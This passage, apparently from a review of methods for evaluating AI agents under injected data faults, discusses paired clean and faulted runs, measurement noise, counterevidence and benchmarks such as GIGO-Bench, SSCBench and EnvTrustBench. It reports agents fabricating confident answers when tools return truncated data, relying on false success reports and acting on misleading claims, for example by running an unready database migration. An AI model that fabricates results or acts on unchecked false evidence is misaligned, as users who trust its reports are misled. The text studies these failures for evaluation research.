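Software that automatically retried failed calls raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 in 10 to all 10. On stale data, where retrying doesn't help, passes went from 4 to 3. The timeouts were an easy case because each fault affected only one call and the second attempt got the true reply. Retrying would help less in an outage that lasted several calls.

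### Whether the difference is the fault

Replaying stored replies removes variation in the tools, but the model can still vary from run to run. *AgentCheck* nevertheless concludes that any difference between two runs must come from the fault, not measurement noise, mainly because a second run of 36 scenarios with the same stored replies gave the same pass/fail results. Even if each result had an 8% chance of changing between runs, an evaluator would see all 36 unchanged about one time in 20.

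The paper's figures suggest that some results did change. It reports two sets of scores for the Llama agent with no remedy applied. The agent passed 77 of 120 tests in the comparison of agents, but 72 in the baseline for the remedies. The scores differ for five of the twelve kinds of fault, some higher and some lower, so at least nine of the 120 results (7.5%) must have changed. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Noise of that size couldn't account for the improvement on timeouts, but it could easily account for the change from 4 to 3 on stale data.

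*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses a better check: it reports the size of the noise next to the effect. In its experiment, language models recommended how much of a household's money to put in stocks. When only the household's stated risk tolerance changed, the recommended share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking the same question twice moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the change came from the input.

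### Twenty-three turns of financial advice

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) applied the paired design to long conversations. They took ten users' 23-turn dialogues from a dataset of financial advice and ran each one twice on each of seven models. At each turn the agent read the user's message, looked up data and news on ten stocks, recommended three to five of them and updated a short memory of the user's goals and risk tolerance. In the faulted sessions the tools reversed the risk scores, so Tesla's score of 5, the riskiest, became 1. The tools also altered other figures and headlines to support the false scores.

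With the fault, between 65% and 93% of turns included a stock that was too risky for the user, depending on the model. Yet the standard ranking score, which compares the agent's list with an expert's, hardly moved, going from 0.744 to 0.723 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The expert's grades are the same for every user, so the score barely drops if a cautious client's list has Amazon in place of Verizon. A paired run can reveal only the harms that its outcome measure covers, and when Wu and colleagues gave no credit for unsuitable stocks, the score fell to between 51% and 74% of its clean level.

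The violation rates should also be compared with those in the clean sessions, where 46% to 78% of turns already included an unsuitable stock, partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from. Wu and colleagues also scored how far the recommendations exceeded the user's risk limit. The fault raised this score by 0.13 to 0.48, to between 1.06 and 1.65. For every model, therefore, more than half of the excess risk measured with the fault was already present in the clean sessions.

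Wu and colleagues repeated some clean sessions to measure noise. They compared the lists of stocks using a distance called drift, which is 0 for identical lists and at most 1. Models run on the researchers' own machines showed no drift between clean repeats, but hosted models showed 0.174 to 0.230. The fault roughly doubled the hosted models' drift. Because a distance can't be negative, noise raises the average drift instead of cancelling out.

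Misleading headlines alone produced a drift of 0.176 in Claude Sonnet, a hosted model, but repeating a clean session produces about as much drift. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that such headlines alone significantly change an agent's advice.

The paper also separates the direct effect of the corrupted replies from their effect through the agent's memory, a split similar to that between immediate and carried-over loss. Nearly all the measurable harm was immediate. With corrupted replies and a clean memory, Claude Sonnet recommended an unsuitable stock in 94.8% of turns, compared with 92.6% under the full fault. A corrupted memory alone produced a drift of 0.186, again close to the noise.

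The experiment's design made any other result unlikely. The users' messages came from recorded dialogues, so a client who would have bought Tesla and lost money made the same remarks in both sessions. Only the agent's memory could carry harm forward, and it had four short fields. The tools also returned false data at every turn, so the steady drift over 23 turns doesn't show that early damage lasts. To test that, an evaluator would need to corrupt the first few turns and then restore the correct data, as happened on the shop's sixth day.

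None of the agents explicitly questioned the data's reliability in 1,563 faulted turns. Claude Sonnet noticed the reversed scores in about 5 of its 230 turns but accepted the tools' figures anyway. A later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models and 1,840 turns and reports unsuitable recommendations in 65% to 99% of them. Its abstract has two versions. According to one, Claude Sonnet detected a problem in about 2% of turns, but this didn't change its recommendations. According to the other, no model pushed back in any turn. Both could be true if noticing a problem doesn't count as pushing back.

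### Frozen states and live runs

Restoring the clean state before each step means testing the agent on a series of frozen situations. These tests take few resources, but their results may not hold once the agent runs freely. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used both frozen tests and free runs to study decision models, which are fast models that pick an agent's next action from a fixed list. The fault was an action that failed silently but was recorded as a success in the agent's log, such as a click on a product option that didn't register on a shopping site.

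In the frozen situations, the models mostly followed the log. When it recorded a failed step as a success, they still ended the task, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then built a gate, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity and blocks such a decision if the last step seems to have failed. The gate distinguished failed steps from successful ones almost perfectly on frozen shopping situations not used to train it.

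They then ran complete agents with different gates on the same tasks and seeds, and made 30% of actions fail silently. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and ALFWorld is a text game about household chores.

| Gate | WebShop, tasks completed | ALFWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Trained on frozen situations | 2.5% | 58.2% |
| Trained on the agent's own runs on other tasks | 13.5% | 61.2% |
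| Blocks decisions at random | 4.5% | 58.2% |

In WebShop, the gate trained on frozen situations blocked 95% of purchases, and the agent did worse than with no gate. In ALFWorld, the gate helped only as much as blocking decisions at random, which works there because most of the blocked steps had failed and needed another try. The live agent wrote a thought before every action and visited pages in a different order, so its situations didn't look like the frozen ones. Training the gate on a few hundred situations from the agent's own runs largely fixed this in WebShop. In ALFWorld, the retrained gate's 3-point lead over random blocking could be due to chance.

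A correct block helps only if the agent then does something useful. In WebShop, the agent often did something else instead of selecting the missing option, and it made 46 purchases with the better gate and 78 without one. A test of single decisions ends before the agent has to recover, so it can't measure this effect.

Evaluators who need single-step tests can reduce the mismatch by starting them from situations in the agent's own runs, including faulted runs. In the five-day example, the restored shop always starts the second day with 10 items, but an agent that read a stale cost the day before would start with 30.

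## Whether the agent could have known

When the shop's agent reads a cost of 4 and orders 60 items, the paired loss shows that the stale price did the harm. It's tempting to add that the agent made a mistake, but the loss alone doesn't support that. The argument about the fault has two premises:

1. The clean run and the faulted run differ only in the fault.
2. Their outcomes differ.

If both are true, the fault caused the difference. To conclude that the agent judged badly, an evaluator needs another premise:

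3. Before it acted, the agent had information that contradicted the faulty value, or could have got it at a reasonable cost.

*Counterevidence* is information that gives the agent a reason or means to doubt a faulty figure. If the feed returns only "unit cost: 4", the agent has none. It has some if the reply also includes a date four months old, or if the agent can check the supplier's price list with one tool call.

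It matters whether the agent could have known "at a reasonable cost", because a check can cost more than it is worth. Suppose the agent knows that when the feed reads 4, there is a chance $f$ that the real cost has risen to 6. Without checking, its best order is $60 - 20f$, which is the right order for the average cost. Checking first would add $20f(1-f)$ to its expected profit, before the price of the check. If the feed is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth 0.95, so an agent that would have to pay 1 for it should order 59 without checking. On a day when the price really is stale, that agent loses about 18 compared with its clean run. No buyer with the same information could do better on average, so an agent can have a large paired loss even if its judgement is perfect.

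### Four models and one missing date

Besanson's main result in GIGO-Bench is a good test of the argument. Besanson gave the purchasing task to four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5), the most expensive of which costs about 15 times as much as the cheapest. On faults labelled metadata-borne, the action-defect rate was 60% for the cheapest model and 62% for the most expensive. The difference before rounding was 1.25 percentage points (95% interval −5.51 to 8.01), so the data are consistent with no difference or with either model having the higher rate.

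None of the models explicitly flagged a problem with the data. Besanson also searched their replies for signs of doubt, but these distinguished faulted episodes from clean ones no better than chance. Besanson plans to have another language model judge the replies as a further check.

Besanson's summary is that "capability does not buy skepticism". To explain the flat result, he predicts the defect rate from the orders of the oracle, the program that buys correctly for whatever price it is given. His formula has no term for the model. In an earlier experiment with the same faults, the formula's predictions differed from the measured rates by 0.015 on average and fell within the measured interval in 15 of 16 conditions.

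He also derives an upper bound on the defect rate when a checker screens the data:

$$\text{ADR} \le \varepsilon\rho\,(1 - ds)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the data contain a material defect, and such a defect leads to a materially wrong action with probability at most $\rho$. The checker detects the defect with probability $d$ and replaces it successfully with probability $s$. Besanson argues that a better model can't raise $d$ above zero if it never receives the metadata.

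That is true, but it follows from the set-up. The agents saw each price without the date, source or version that would have shown it was wrong, and their instructions gave the newsvendor policy but didn't mention data quality. Any model that can do the arithmetic will then place nearly the same order. The formula's accuracy confirms that the agent did the arithmetic, but it can't show whether a better model is more sceptical, because these agents had little reason to doubt the prices.

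Besanson nearly concedes this. He says the evidence supports only a narrow result, that a larger model alone can't recover missing metadata. He also notes that all four models come from one company and that price isn't a scientific measure of capability.

The experiment still has some value. A model could have requested the price's date or hedged its order in case prices had moved, and apparently none did so often enough to change the results. A firm whose data feed strips out dates can also still learn that a more expensive model is unlikely to fix the problem.

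### With the date in view

A better test of scepticism would repeat the four-model experiment with the date field visible in both runs. The clean run would show a cost of 6, updated today, and the faulted run a cost of 4, updated four months ago. If the defect rate fell only for the more expensive models, greater capability would bring more scepticism. If it stayed near 60% for all four, the result would support Besanson's summary. The evaluator should also include old prices that are still correct, to tell whether an agent is using judgement or just rejecting every old price.

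Research on question answering suggests the form of the metadata would matter a lot. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 50 recommendations that official sources later reversed. They gave models the same old document under two evaluation dates, one when the advice still applied and one after it had been replaced, and had them choose between the old answer and the new one. The score is the share of old answers at the earlier date minus the share at the later date. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the change of date made no difference.

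| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in prose | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, all four models did badly. When the document stated when its advice stopped applying, the large models switched answers almost perfectly, but the small ones mostly didn't. In the shop, "updated four months ago" might help any agent very little, while "valid until 31 May" could separate the better models from the worse. This is a guess, since these are older models answering two-choice questions, and a stated expiry date requires little more than comparing two dates.

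Instructions also affect what counts as a mistake. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, so it already had knowledge that contradicted the wrong answer. An outdated document led Llama 8B to get 30% of these questions wrong and Qwen 7B 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. It is hard to call the extra errors bad judgement, since the model was doing what it was told.

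An agent may also need to know how much time has passed since it last looked something up. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations, each in three versions that differed only in the delay before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should look the answer up again or reply from what it had. Without timestamps, the three versions were identical text, so agents couldn't tell them apart, and they matched these judgements about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps they could, but no model scored above 65% (chance is 50%), so only this result reveals a weakness in the agents.

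### What a checker could see

Besanson also measured whether two checkers, separate from the agent, could find the faults. The *critic* reads only the content of each record. The *gate* is a program with fixed rules that also reads the metadata and can replace a bad value with a known good one. Each class had 100 faulted episodes.

| Fault class | Assigned label | Critic detects | Gate detects |
|---|---|---|---|
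| Stale master data | Metadata-borne | 0% | 100% |
| Superseded golden record | Metadata-borne | 100% | 100% |
| Silent unit change | Metadata-borne | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible outlier | Metadata-borne | 0% | 0% |
| Schema drift | Payload-visible | 0% | 100% |
| Missing mandatory field | Payload-visible | 72% | 100% |
| Cross-source contradiction | Payload-visible | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate vendor with conflicting terms | Payload-visible | 0% | 0% |

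Before the experiment, Besanson predicted that the two would do about equally well on payload-visible faults and that the gate would be far ahead on metadata-borne ones. He reports that the prediction failed. Averaged over the four classes in each group, the gate led by 75% to 43% on payload-visible faults and by 50% to 25% on metadata-borne ones, so its lead was larger on the faults where he had expected the two to be about equal.

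The results for two fault classes contradicted their assigned labels. The critic missed schema drift, which was labeled visible in the content, because it had no rule for the expected format. It caught every superseded record, although that class was labeled invisible to it, because the current record appeared next to the old one and the two conflicted.

The four-model result is hard to interpret for superseded records because it pools them with the other metadata-borne faults. The purchasing agents couldn't have known a record was superseded if they saw only the old one, but if they also saw both records, they had counterevidence and failed to mention it, which would be a failure of judgement. Separate results for this class, with a note of exactly what the agents saw, would show whether they could have known.

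Besanson lists no visible sign of silent unit changes anywhere in the record, so no reader of the record could have spotted them. They caused most of the loss in one of his experiments. The duplicate vendors' conflicting terms, by contrast, were in the data, but the gate didn't compare entries filed under different keys. A checker's failure to detect a fault therefore doesn't prove that the information was missing.

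The gate depends on its inputs as much as the agents do. When Besanson degraded all the metadata, the gate's detection rate on the faults it covers fell from 83% to 67%. The drop was biggest for stale prices because the gate, like the agents, can't tell an old price from a new one without a date.

Detecting more faults didn't clearly save more money. In a further comparison, the gate found 62% of faults and the critic 31%, and neither blocked any correct data. The mean remaining loss was 294 with the gate and 311 with the critic. Besanson says that the gate dominates the critic, but the 95% intervals for the losses, 104 to 498 and 120 to 516, overlap almost completely. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, particularly if both checkers faced the same episodes. An interval for the paired difference of 17 would be more informative, but Besanson doesn't give one. The extra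 saving was probably small because neither checker could catch the costly unit changes.

GIGO-Bench also includes two comparisons that use the true value. In the first, an oracle always acts on the correct price. The second simulates cleaning the data at its source by restoring the correct value in a fraction $v$ of the faulted episodes. In the shop, this would reduce the average loss from 20 to $20(1-v)$, and perfect cleaning would remove it.

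Neither case requires detecting faults, because the benchmark stores which records it corrupted and what they contained before. The results are therefore upper bounds on what perfect information could save. A real checker or agent that falls short of them may still have done as well as it could with the information it had.

### Counterevidence in each run

*SSCBench* tests the third premise directly by recording whether and when each agent saw counterevidence. The benchmark has 120 cases based on airline reservations and shop orders, and counterevidence must meet five conditions to count as valid.

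| Condition | What it would require in the shop |
|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the feed, such as the supplier's own price list |
| Entity | It concerns this item and not a similar one |
| Scope | It gives today's cost and not last year's |
| Independence | The fault hasn't altered it, so a report copied from the stale feed doesn't count |
| Sufficiency | With what the agent already knows, it is enough to contradict the 4 |

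The last condition excludes anything that only the evaluator knows. A listed price of "12 a box" contradicts a unit cost of 4 only if the agent knows how many items are in a box.

*First use* is the first message or action after the fault that depends on the affected fact. Counterevidence can prevent a mistake there only if it arrives earlier. Before admitting a case, the researchers had to show at least one legitimate way for an agent to find the counterevidence in time. They then checked whether each agent had found it.

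The researchers tested five models and collected 1,191 faulted runs, including repeats. The main analysis uses only the first run of each model on each case.

| Fault | Where the counterevidence is | Counterevidence before first use | Runs that relied on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | The outbound date, in the same reply | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment category changed | The payment's identifier, in the same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
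| Item's option changed | A product record, which the agent may have to look up | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Update dropped, but reported as successful | The reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

(The 58 runs in the third row leave out control cases. The 57 in the last row is the total implied by the rates for each model.)

The return dates are the strongest evidence of bad judgement. A return flight can't leave before the outbound one, and the agent had both dates, but it still relied on the false date in every run.

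The dropped updates are harder to interpret. Of the 101 runs in which the agent relied on the false report of success, it never saw any counterevidence in 57, saw it before first using the report in 17, and saw it only afterwards in 27. Reporting that the agent fell for the fault in 72% of runs would accurately describe how far the error spread, but the agent could be said to have ignored the evidence in only 17 runs.

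Based on the rates by model, 17 of the 57 runs that saw the unchanged reservation in time (30%) still relied on the false report, as did all 84 runs that didn't see it in time. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in only one. DeepSeek Flash reread it in time in 25 of 30 runs but, going by the published rates, still relied on the report in 13 or 14 of those 25. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the counterevidence and relied on the report in all 30 runs.

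Whether failing to check is bad judgement depends on how much effort the check takes and how likely it is to find something. Rereading a reservation takes one call, and leaving a customer without a flight is serious, so the check seems worthwhile. But according to the tool's description, "success" meant the change had gone through. Such a report might be false once in 10,000 live uses, but it was false in every test in the benchmark.

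The evaluator's choice of interface also affected what agents found out. In 115 matched pairs, the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. The number that reread it fell from 61 to 18, the number that did so before first use fell from 54 to 0, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. Timing could also vary between repeated runs with the same case and model. In 11 of 89 groups of such runs, the counterevidence arrived at a different stage in at least one run. Evaluators therefore have to check the timing in every run rather than assume it from the case design.

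It is difficult to detect automatically when an agent first relied on a fault. Three human reviewers agreed closely on this, but the best automated method found the exact step in only 51% of cases. It also reported reliance in 16 of 30 faulted runs where the agent had not relied on the fault.

### Testing only what the agent can already do

In *SSCBench*, a model receives a fault only on tasks that it has already solved without one. This removes tasks that the model would have failed anyway, so incompetence isn't mistaken for a reaction to the fault. It also excludes agents like the buyer who always orders 50, who would fail any clean task that depends on the cost.

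The rule gives each model a different set of tasks. On the changed-option fault, the five models qualified for between 18 and 22 of the 30 cases. This can make a weaker agent look more robust. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and a fault breaks 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones for any agent. A strong agent that solves all 100 without the fault would show a failure rate of 40%. A weak agent that solves only the easy ones would show 20% and look twice as robust, although the fault affects both agents equally on every task they share.

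The simplest remedy is to compare agents only on the tasks that all of them solved. *SSCBench* includes this comparison, and models still differed in when they found counterevidence. However, the shared tasks are probably the easiest, so the results may not apply to harder ones.

A single clean success can also be luck. An agent that solves a task 70% of the time will fail 30% of clean reruns, even if its first run succeeded. An evaluator who uses that first success as the baseline and then injects a harmless fault would wrongly blame the fault for those failures. Evaluators can avoid this by using one clean run to select the tasks and a fresh clean run for the comparison. *SSCBench* mostly avoids the problem because it counts reliance on the injected error, which can't happen in a clean run.

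Filtering on the outcome is more dangerous when the result is a sum of money. Suppose the evaluator kept only the days when the shop's clean run made a profit. Demand exceeds 24 on those days, so the filter removes many of the days when the stale cost does the most harm. The average paired loss on the remaining days is about −12, so the stale cost seems to make the shop richer. To exclude poor buyers, the evaluator should filter on whether the clean order was sensible, since the day's profit also depends on luck.

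### When the agent could have checked

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduced EnvTrustBench, a benchmark of 55 cases in which the agent can always check the truth. The cases include choosing a backup to restore and deciding whether to run a database migration. In each case, a plausible but false claim supports a wrong action. In an example on the project's page, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, a misleading message says that a migration has passed its compatibility checks. The agent should block the migration until the authoritative records show that it is ready.

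Sheng and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Agents completed the wrong action in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%. The average for each combination ranged from 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw.

Here the choice of model made a large difference, unlike in Besanson's four-model experiment. In the migration scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the wrong action in all 25 runs, while other combinations failed every run. Sheng and colleagues describe how the Sonnet agent read a downloaded helper script, noticed that running it would overwrite the decision, and looked up the current records first. But the same agent failed every run when it had to choose how to connect to a login service, so checking in one kind of task doesn't guarantee checking in another.

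The scaffold may matter too. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 67% in Codex and between 75% and 90% in the other scaffolds. Sheng and colleagues also examined the code of four open-source scaffolds. All four could block an agent from taking certain actions, but none had a general feature for keeping information about how fresh the data were. An agent in one of these scaffolds may therefore read a value without its date, as Besanson's buyers did.

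Sheng and colleagues describe the cases as stress tests, and they used feedback from earlier runs to design later cases, which may have made the benchmark harder. The 83% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice. Even when there is a way to check the truth, a careful person might not think to use it, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much effort the check takes.

EnvTrustBench also lacks a clean comparison, because all 3,850 runs contained a misleading claim. Sheng and colleagues assume that the agents would have done the task correctly without it. They check that the agent's record links the wrong action to the claim, which makes the assumption more plausible. But an agent that would have run the migration anyway could cite the misleading message as its reason. Running the same 55 cases without the false claims would show how many of the 3,206 failures the claims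 caused.

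## Whether injected faults stand for real ones

In the shop, an out-of-date cost that is 2 too low loses the shopkeeper 20 a day on average. Paired runs can establish that figure even though the evaluator invented the fault, because the loss depends on the wrong number and not on how it got into the feed. But the shopkeeper wants to know how much bad data will cost over the next year. To predict that, the evaluator must also claim that the injected faults resemble the ones the shop will meet in kind, size, frequency and timing, and that the test uses the same sort of decisions the shop will face.

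Suppose faults of class $k$ affect a share $f_k$ of decisions and lose $m_k$ on average each time. If no decision suffers two faults at once, the expected loss per decision is

$$\bar{L} = \sum_k f_k\, m_k$$

Paired runs estimate $m_k$. They can't estimate $f_k$, because the evaluator decides how often to inject each fault.

The frequencies of the faults can determine which agent looks better. Suppose the shop could use either of two agents. The first checks the date on every cost, so it loses only 2 a day to a stale cost, but it accepts any cost with a current date. If the feed silently switches from the cost per item to the cost per pair, this agent reads 12, buys nothing and loses 80. The second agent ignores dates and loses 20 to a stale cost, but it compares each cost with last week's and usually queries one that has doubled, so it loses only 10 to a unit change.

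| Mix of faults | Mean loss, agent that checks dates | Mean loss, agent that checks for jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% stale costs, 50% unit changes | 41 | 15 |
| 95% stale costs, 5% unit changes | 5.9 | 19.5 |

The agent that checks dates is better when unit changes make up less than about 20% of the faults and stale data makes up the rest. An evaluator who injected the two faults equally often would recommend the wrong agent to a shop with that mix.

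Published results show the same sensitivity. In *AgentCheck*, the agent passed 89 of 120 tests when running on GPT-4.1 mini and 77 when running on Llama. Most of that gap comes from failed tools, where GPT-4.1 mini passed 39 of 40 tests and Llama passed 26. Llama did slightly better on malicious content, passing 38 tests to GPT-4.1 mini's 35, although a difference of three tests could easily be chance. The totals give all twelve kinds of fault equal weight, but the faults are unlikely to occur equally often in any live system.

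The mix of injected faults also affects how agents seem to fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports 2,100 faulted runs by four agents. When a tool returned a plausible reply with part of the data missing, the agents confidently made up an answer in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied them access to a file, they admitted failure in 78.1% of runs. The same agents could therefore look honest about their failures to an evaluator who injected mostly access errors, and dishonest to one who injected mostly truncated replies.

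Injected faults need to match real ones in size and timing as well as in class. The shop's loss grows with the square of the error, so it loses 25 a day when its costs are wrong by 1 half the time and by 3 the other half, although the average error is still 2. A feed that falls behind whenever the supplier revises its prices goes stale just when the old cost is most misleading, whereas an injector that serves last month's cost on random days will often serve one that is still correct.

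The fault rate can change what the agent should do. As the previous section showed, checking a doubtful cost is worth $20f(1-f)$ to the shop when the chance of an error is $f$. That comes to 3.2 if the feed is wrong 20% of the time and about 0.4 if it is wrong 2% of the time. If a check costs 1, the agent should check in the first case but not in the second. An agent tuned on a test with many faults might therefore check too much in ordinary use.

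### Where GIGO-Bench's rates come from

Besanson injects each of GIGO-Bench's eight fault classes at rates of 2, 5, 10 and 20%. He bases these rates on published figures for bad data in general. One article found that 47% of newly created records had at least one critical error. In surveys, organisations estimated that 17% to 32% of their data was inaccurate. A study of websites found that sources conflicted on about 70% of items. Besanson concludes that 20% is at the low end of the range of these figures and that 2% to 10% represents a single, well-managed source.

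None of these figures measures how often an agent reads a wrong price. A record counts towards the 47% if any of its fields has a critical error. If each record had 20 fields and errors struck them independently and equally often, only about 3% of the fields would need to be wrong to produce that figure. When two websites disagree, at least one of them may still be right, and an agent that uses only that one encounters no fault. Organisations' estimates of the quality of their own data are opinions. The injection rates look like reasonable round numbers for a stress test, but the evidence doesn't support using them to predict how often real faults occur.

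The published figures also cover all errors together, while the benchmark applies its rates to each class of error separately. This makes a silent unit change as common as a stale price. Besanson calibrated much of the injector's behaviour within each class using values from the literature and public datasets with labelled errors. But neither plausible outliers nor silent unit changes had a public base rate, so he used default settings for both and flagged them as defaults.

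Other researchers also choose round error rates. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes a test of error-detection methods on ten datasets with errors in 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells. In a table with ten columns, independent errors in 10% of cells would leave about 65% of rows with at least one error, and at 30% nearly every row would have one. On cleaner data, with fewer errors to find, a much larger share of a detector's alarms would probably be false.

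### One fault and most of the loss

The unit change shows how much the weights matter. Besanson measured how much of the total loss the gate, his rule-based checker, could remove. If $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss with no checker and $L_{\text{gate}}$ is the loss with the gate, each averaged over the classes in proportion to their episodes, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{gate}}}{L_{\text{none}}}$$

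He had predicted a recovery of at least 0.80. The result was −0.04, so the loss was slightly larger with the gate than without it. The gate has no rule to detect silent unit changes, which accounted for 83% of the recoverable loss. When he excluded them, recovery rose to 0.62.

Besanson attributes the low total to that missing rule and says that running more episodes couldn't change it. The published figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If the loss without the gate is 100, unit changes account for 83 and the other faults for 17. A recovery of 0.62 on the other faults saves about 11, so total recovery would be about 0.11 if the gate made no difference to unit changes. The published total is −0.04, which means the loss from unit changes must have been about 15 higher with the gate.

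A checker that never detects a unit change probably didn't cause that increase. A more likely explanation is that the agent's replies or the episodes differed between the two sets of runs. Because the rule is missing, the gate can't save any of the 83, which limits total recovery to at most 0.17, but the negative sign may well be due to chance.

The total also depends on how often unit changes occur, which nobody has measured. If they were a tenth as common, and the gate still made no difference to them, recovery would be about 0.42. Depending on their frequency, recovery could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.62 with the same gate and the same loss per fault. Even 0.62 is below the 0.80 target, so Besanson's prediction fails however rare unit changes are, unless the mix of other faults also changes.

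### A second task with different faults

Besanson also applied the gate's rules to the earlier promotion task, in which a program decides which customers qualify for an offer. The gate recovered all the loss from that task's six faults.

The experiment used no language model, so its result can't show how an agent would behave in the task. The purchasing task included faults that the gate has no rule for, while the gate's existing rules on freshness, versions and missing fields covered all six promotion faults. Most of the difference between −0.04 and 1.00 probably comes from which faults Besanson chose to inject, so it doesn't show that the gate works better on promotions than on purchasing.

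The task's overall defect rate of 31% also depends on the mix of faults, because nearly all the defects came from expired campaigns and missing consent. If the six faults had equal weight, the other four must have had an average defect rate below 1%. A company that ended its campaigns on time and kept good consent records might see a rate near 1% instead of 31%.

### Images, labels and tables

Researchers in other fields have compared artificial errors with real ones, and some of the longest-running work is in image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness*, discussed earlier, used artificial fog, blur and noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared artificial changes with natural ones, including ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. For each natural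 change, the researchers looked for the artificial changes that produced the most closely matching results.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) noted that robustness to the usual artificial corruptions had not correlated with robustness to natural ones in earlier experiments. It found that some selections of artificial corruptions predicted robustness to natural ones much better than others did.

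Newer results are more favourable, at least for image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' scores on artificial corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over types of object and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern and concludes that researchers no longer need to collect real photographs taken in such conditions.

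Some of the artificial corruptions imitate conditions in the real photographs, such as fog and snow, so the close match between artificial and real results may not extend to problems that nobody thought to imitate. The correlation between models also shows only that those with higher scores on artificial fog tend to have higher scores on real fog. It would be the same if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real fog. That may not matter for choosing a model, but it does for predicting how much accuracy the model will lose.

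A useful compromise is to inject real faults at a controlled rate. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) did this for mislabelled training data by collecting real wrong labels from the web and controlling their share of a dataset. Earlier controlled experiments had been limited to artificial label errors. An evaluator of purchasing agents could similarly collect stale prices from old supplier records and inject them at a chosen rate. The size of the price errors would then be realistic, although their frequency would still be artificial.

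If real errors are too scarce to reuse, an evaluator can still copy their pattern. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) proposes estimating from real data how often each true label turns into each wrong one, then generating label errors at those rates. It also uses a measure of how errors are distributed among similar examples.

For tables of business data, the most relevant comparison is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*. They trained a language model called TableEG on real errors from 12 datasets to produce similar errors. They compared it with BART, the rule-based tool described earlier, and with GPT-3.5, an older language model without this training.

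In their example from a film database, BART might change the title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and the running time "142 min" to "142 mix", while TableEG might substitute "The Truman Show" and "521 min". A spelling check would catch BART's title, but TableEG's is a real film title in the wrong row, much like a stale price. An evaluator who injected only errors like BART's would overestimate how many errors an agent or checker can detect.

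TableEG's errors averaged 78% similarity to real ones, against 50% for GPT-3.5 and 49% for BART, a rule-based tool. The similarity score uses TableEG's own internal representation of the text, which may favour it, and TableEG's lead narrowed on datasets it hadn't seen in training. A separate measure compared how errors were spread across the columns of a table of flights. TableEG scored 82, GPT-3.5 45 and BART 35, which suggests that BART put many of its errors in the wrong columns.

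Liu and colleagues also report that, in nearly all their tests, error-detection programs performed about as well on TableEG's errors as on real ones. This is encouraging for anyone testing a detector, but an agent that spends money based on a table might still lose different amounts to two errors that are equally easy to detect.

### Software and agents

Artificial software faults can differ depending on how they are made. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by language models with faults from ProFIPy, a rule-based tool, in the cloud platform OpenStack. About half the runs failed visibly with either source (44 of 79 with the language models, 21 of 43 with ProFIPy). But in the same functions, the language models' faults caused more crashes and ProFIPy's caused more silent corruption. The two sources can't both match the real mix of failures, and an evaluator interested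 in silent faults would reach different conclusions depending on which one they used.

Two kinds of change can have different effects even when they are the same size. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) edited questions without changing their answers. When the two kinds of edit were matched by how much text had changed, agents gave a different answer 19.7 percentage points more often if the edit replaced meaningful words than if it changed the order or layout or added an irrelevant sentence. The study used rewritten questions rather than faulty data, but the result suggests that faults shouldn't be described by size alone.

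The closest comparison for data agents is *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026). In it, agents had to find the cause of a fault in a data pipeline, the series of steps that turns raw records into reports. Some faults were injected, and others came from real incidents for which the researchers could reproduce the pipeline's state before and after the repair.

| Model | Correct cause, injected faults | Correct cause, real incidents |
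|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
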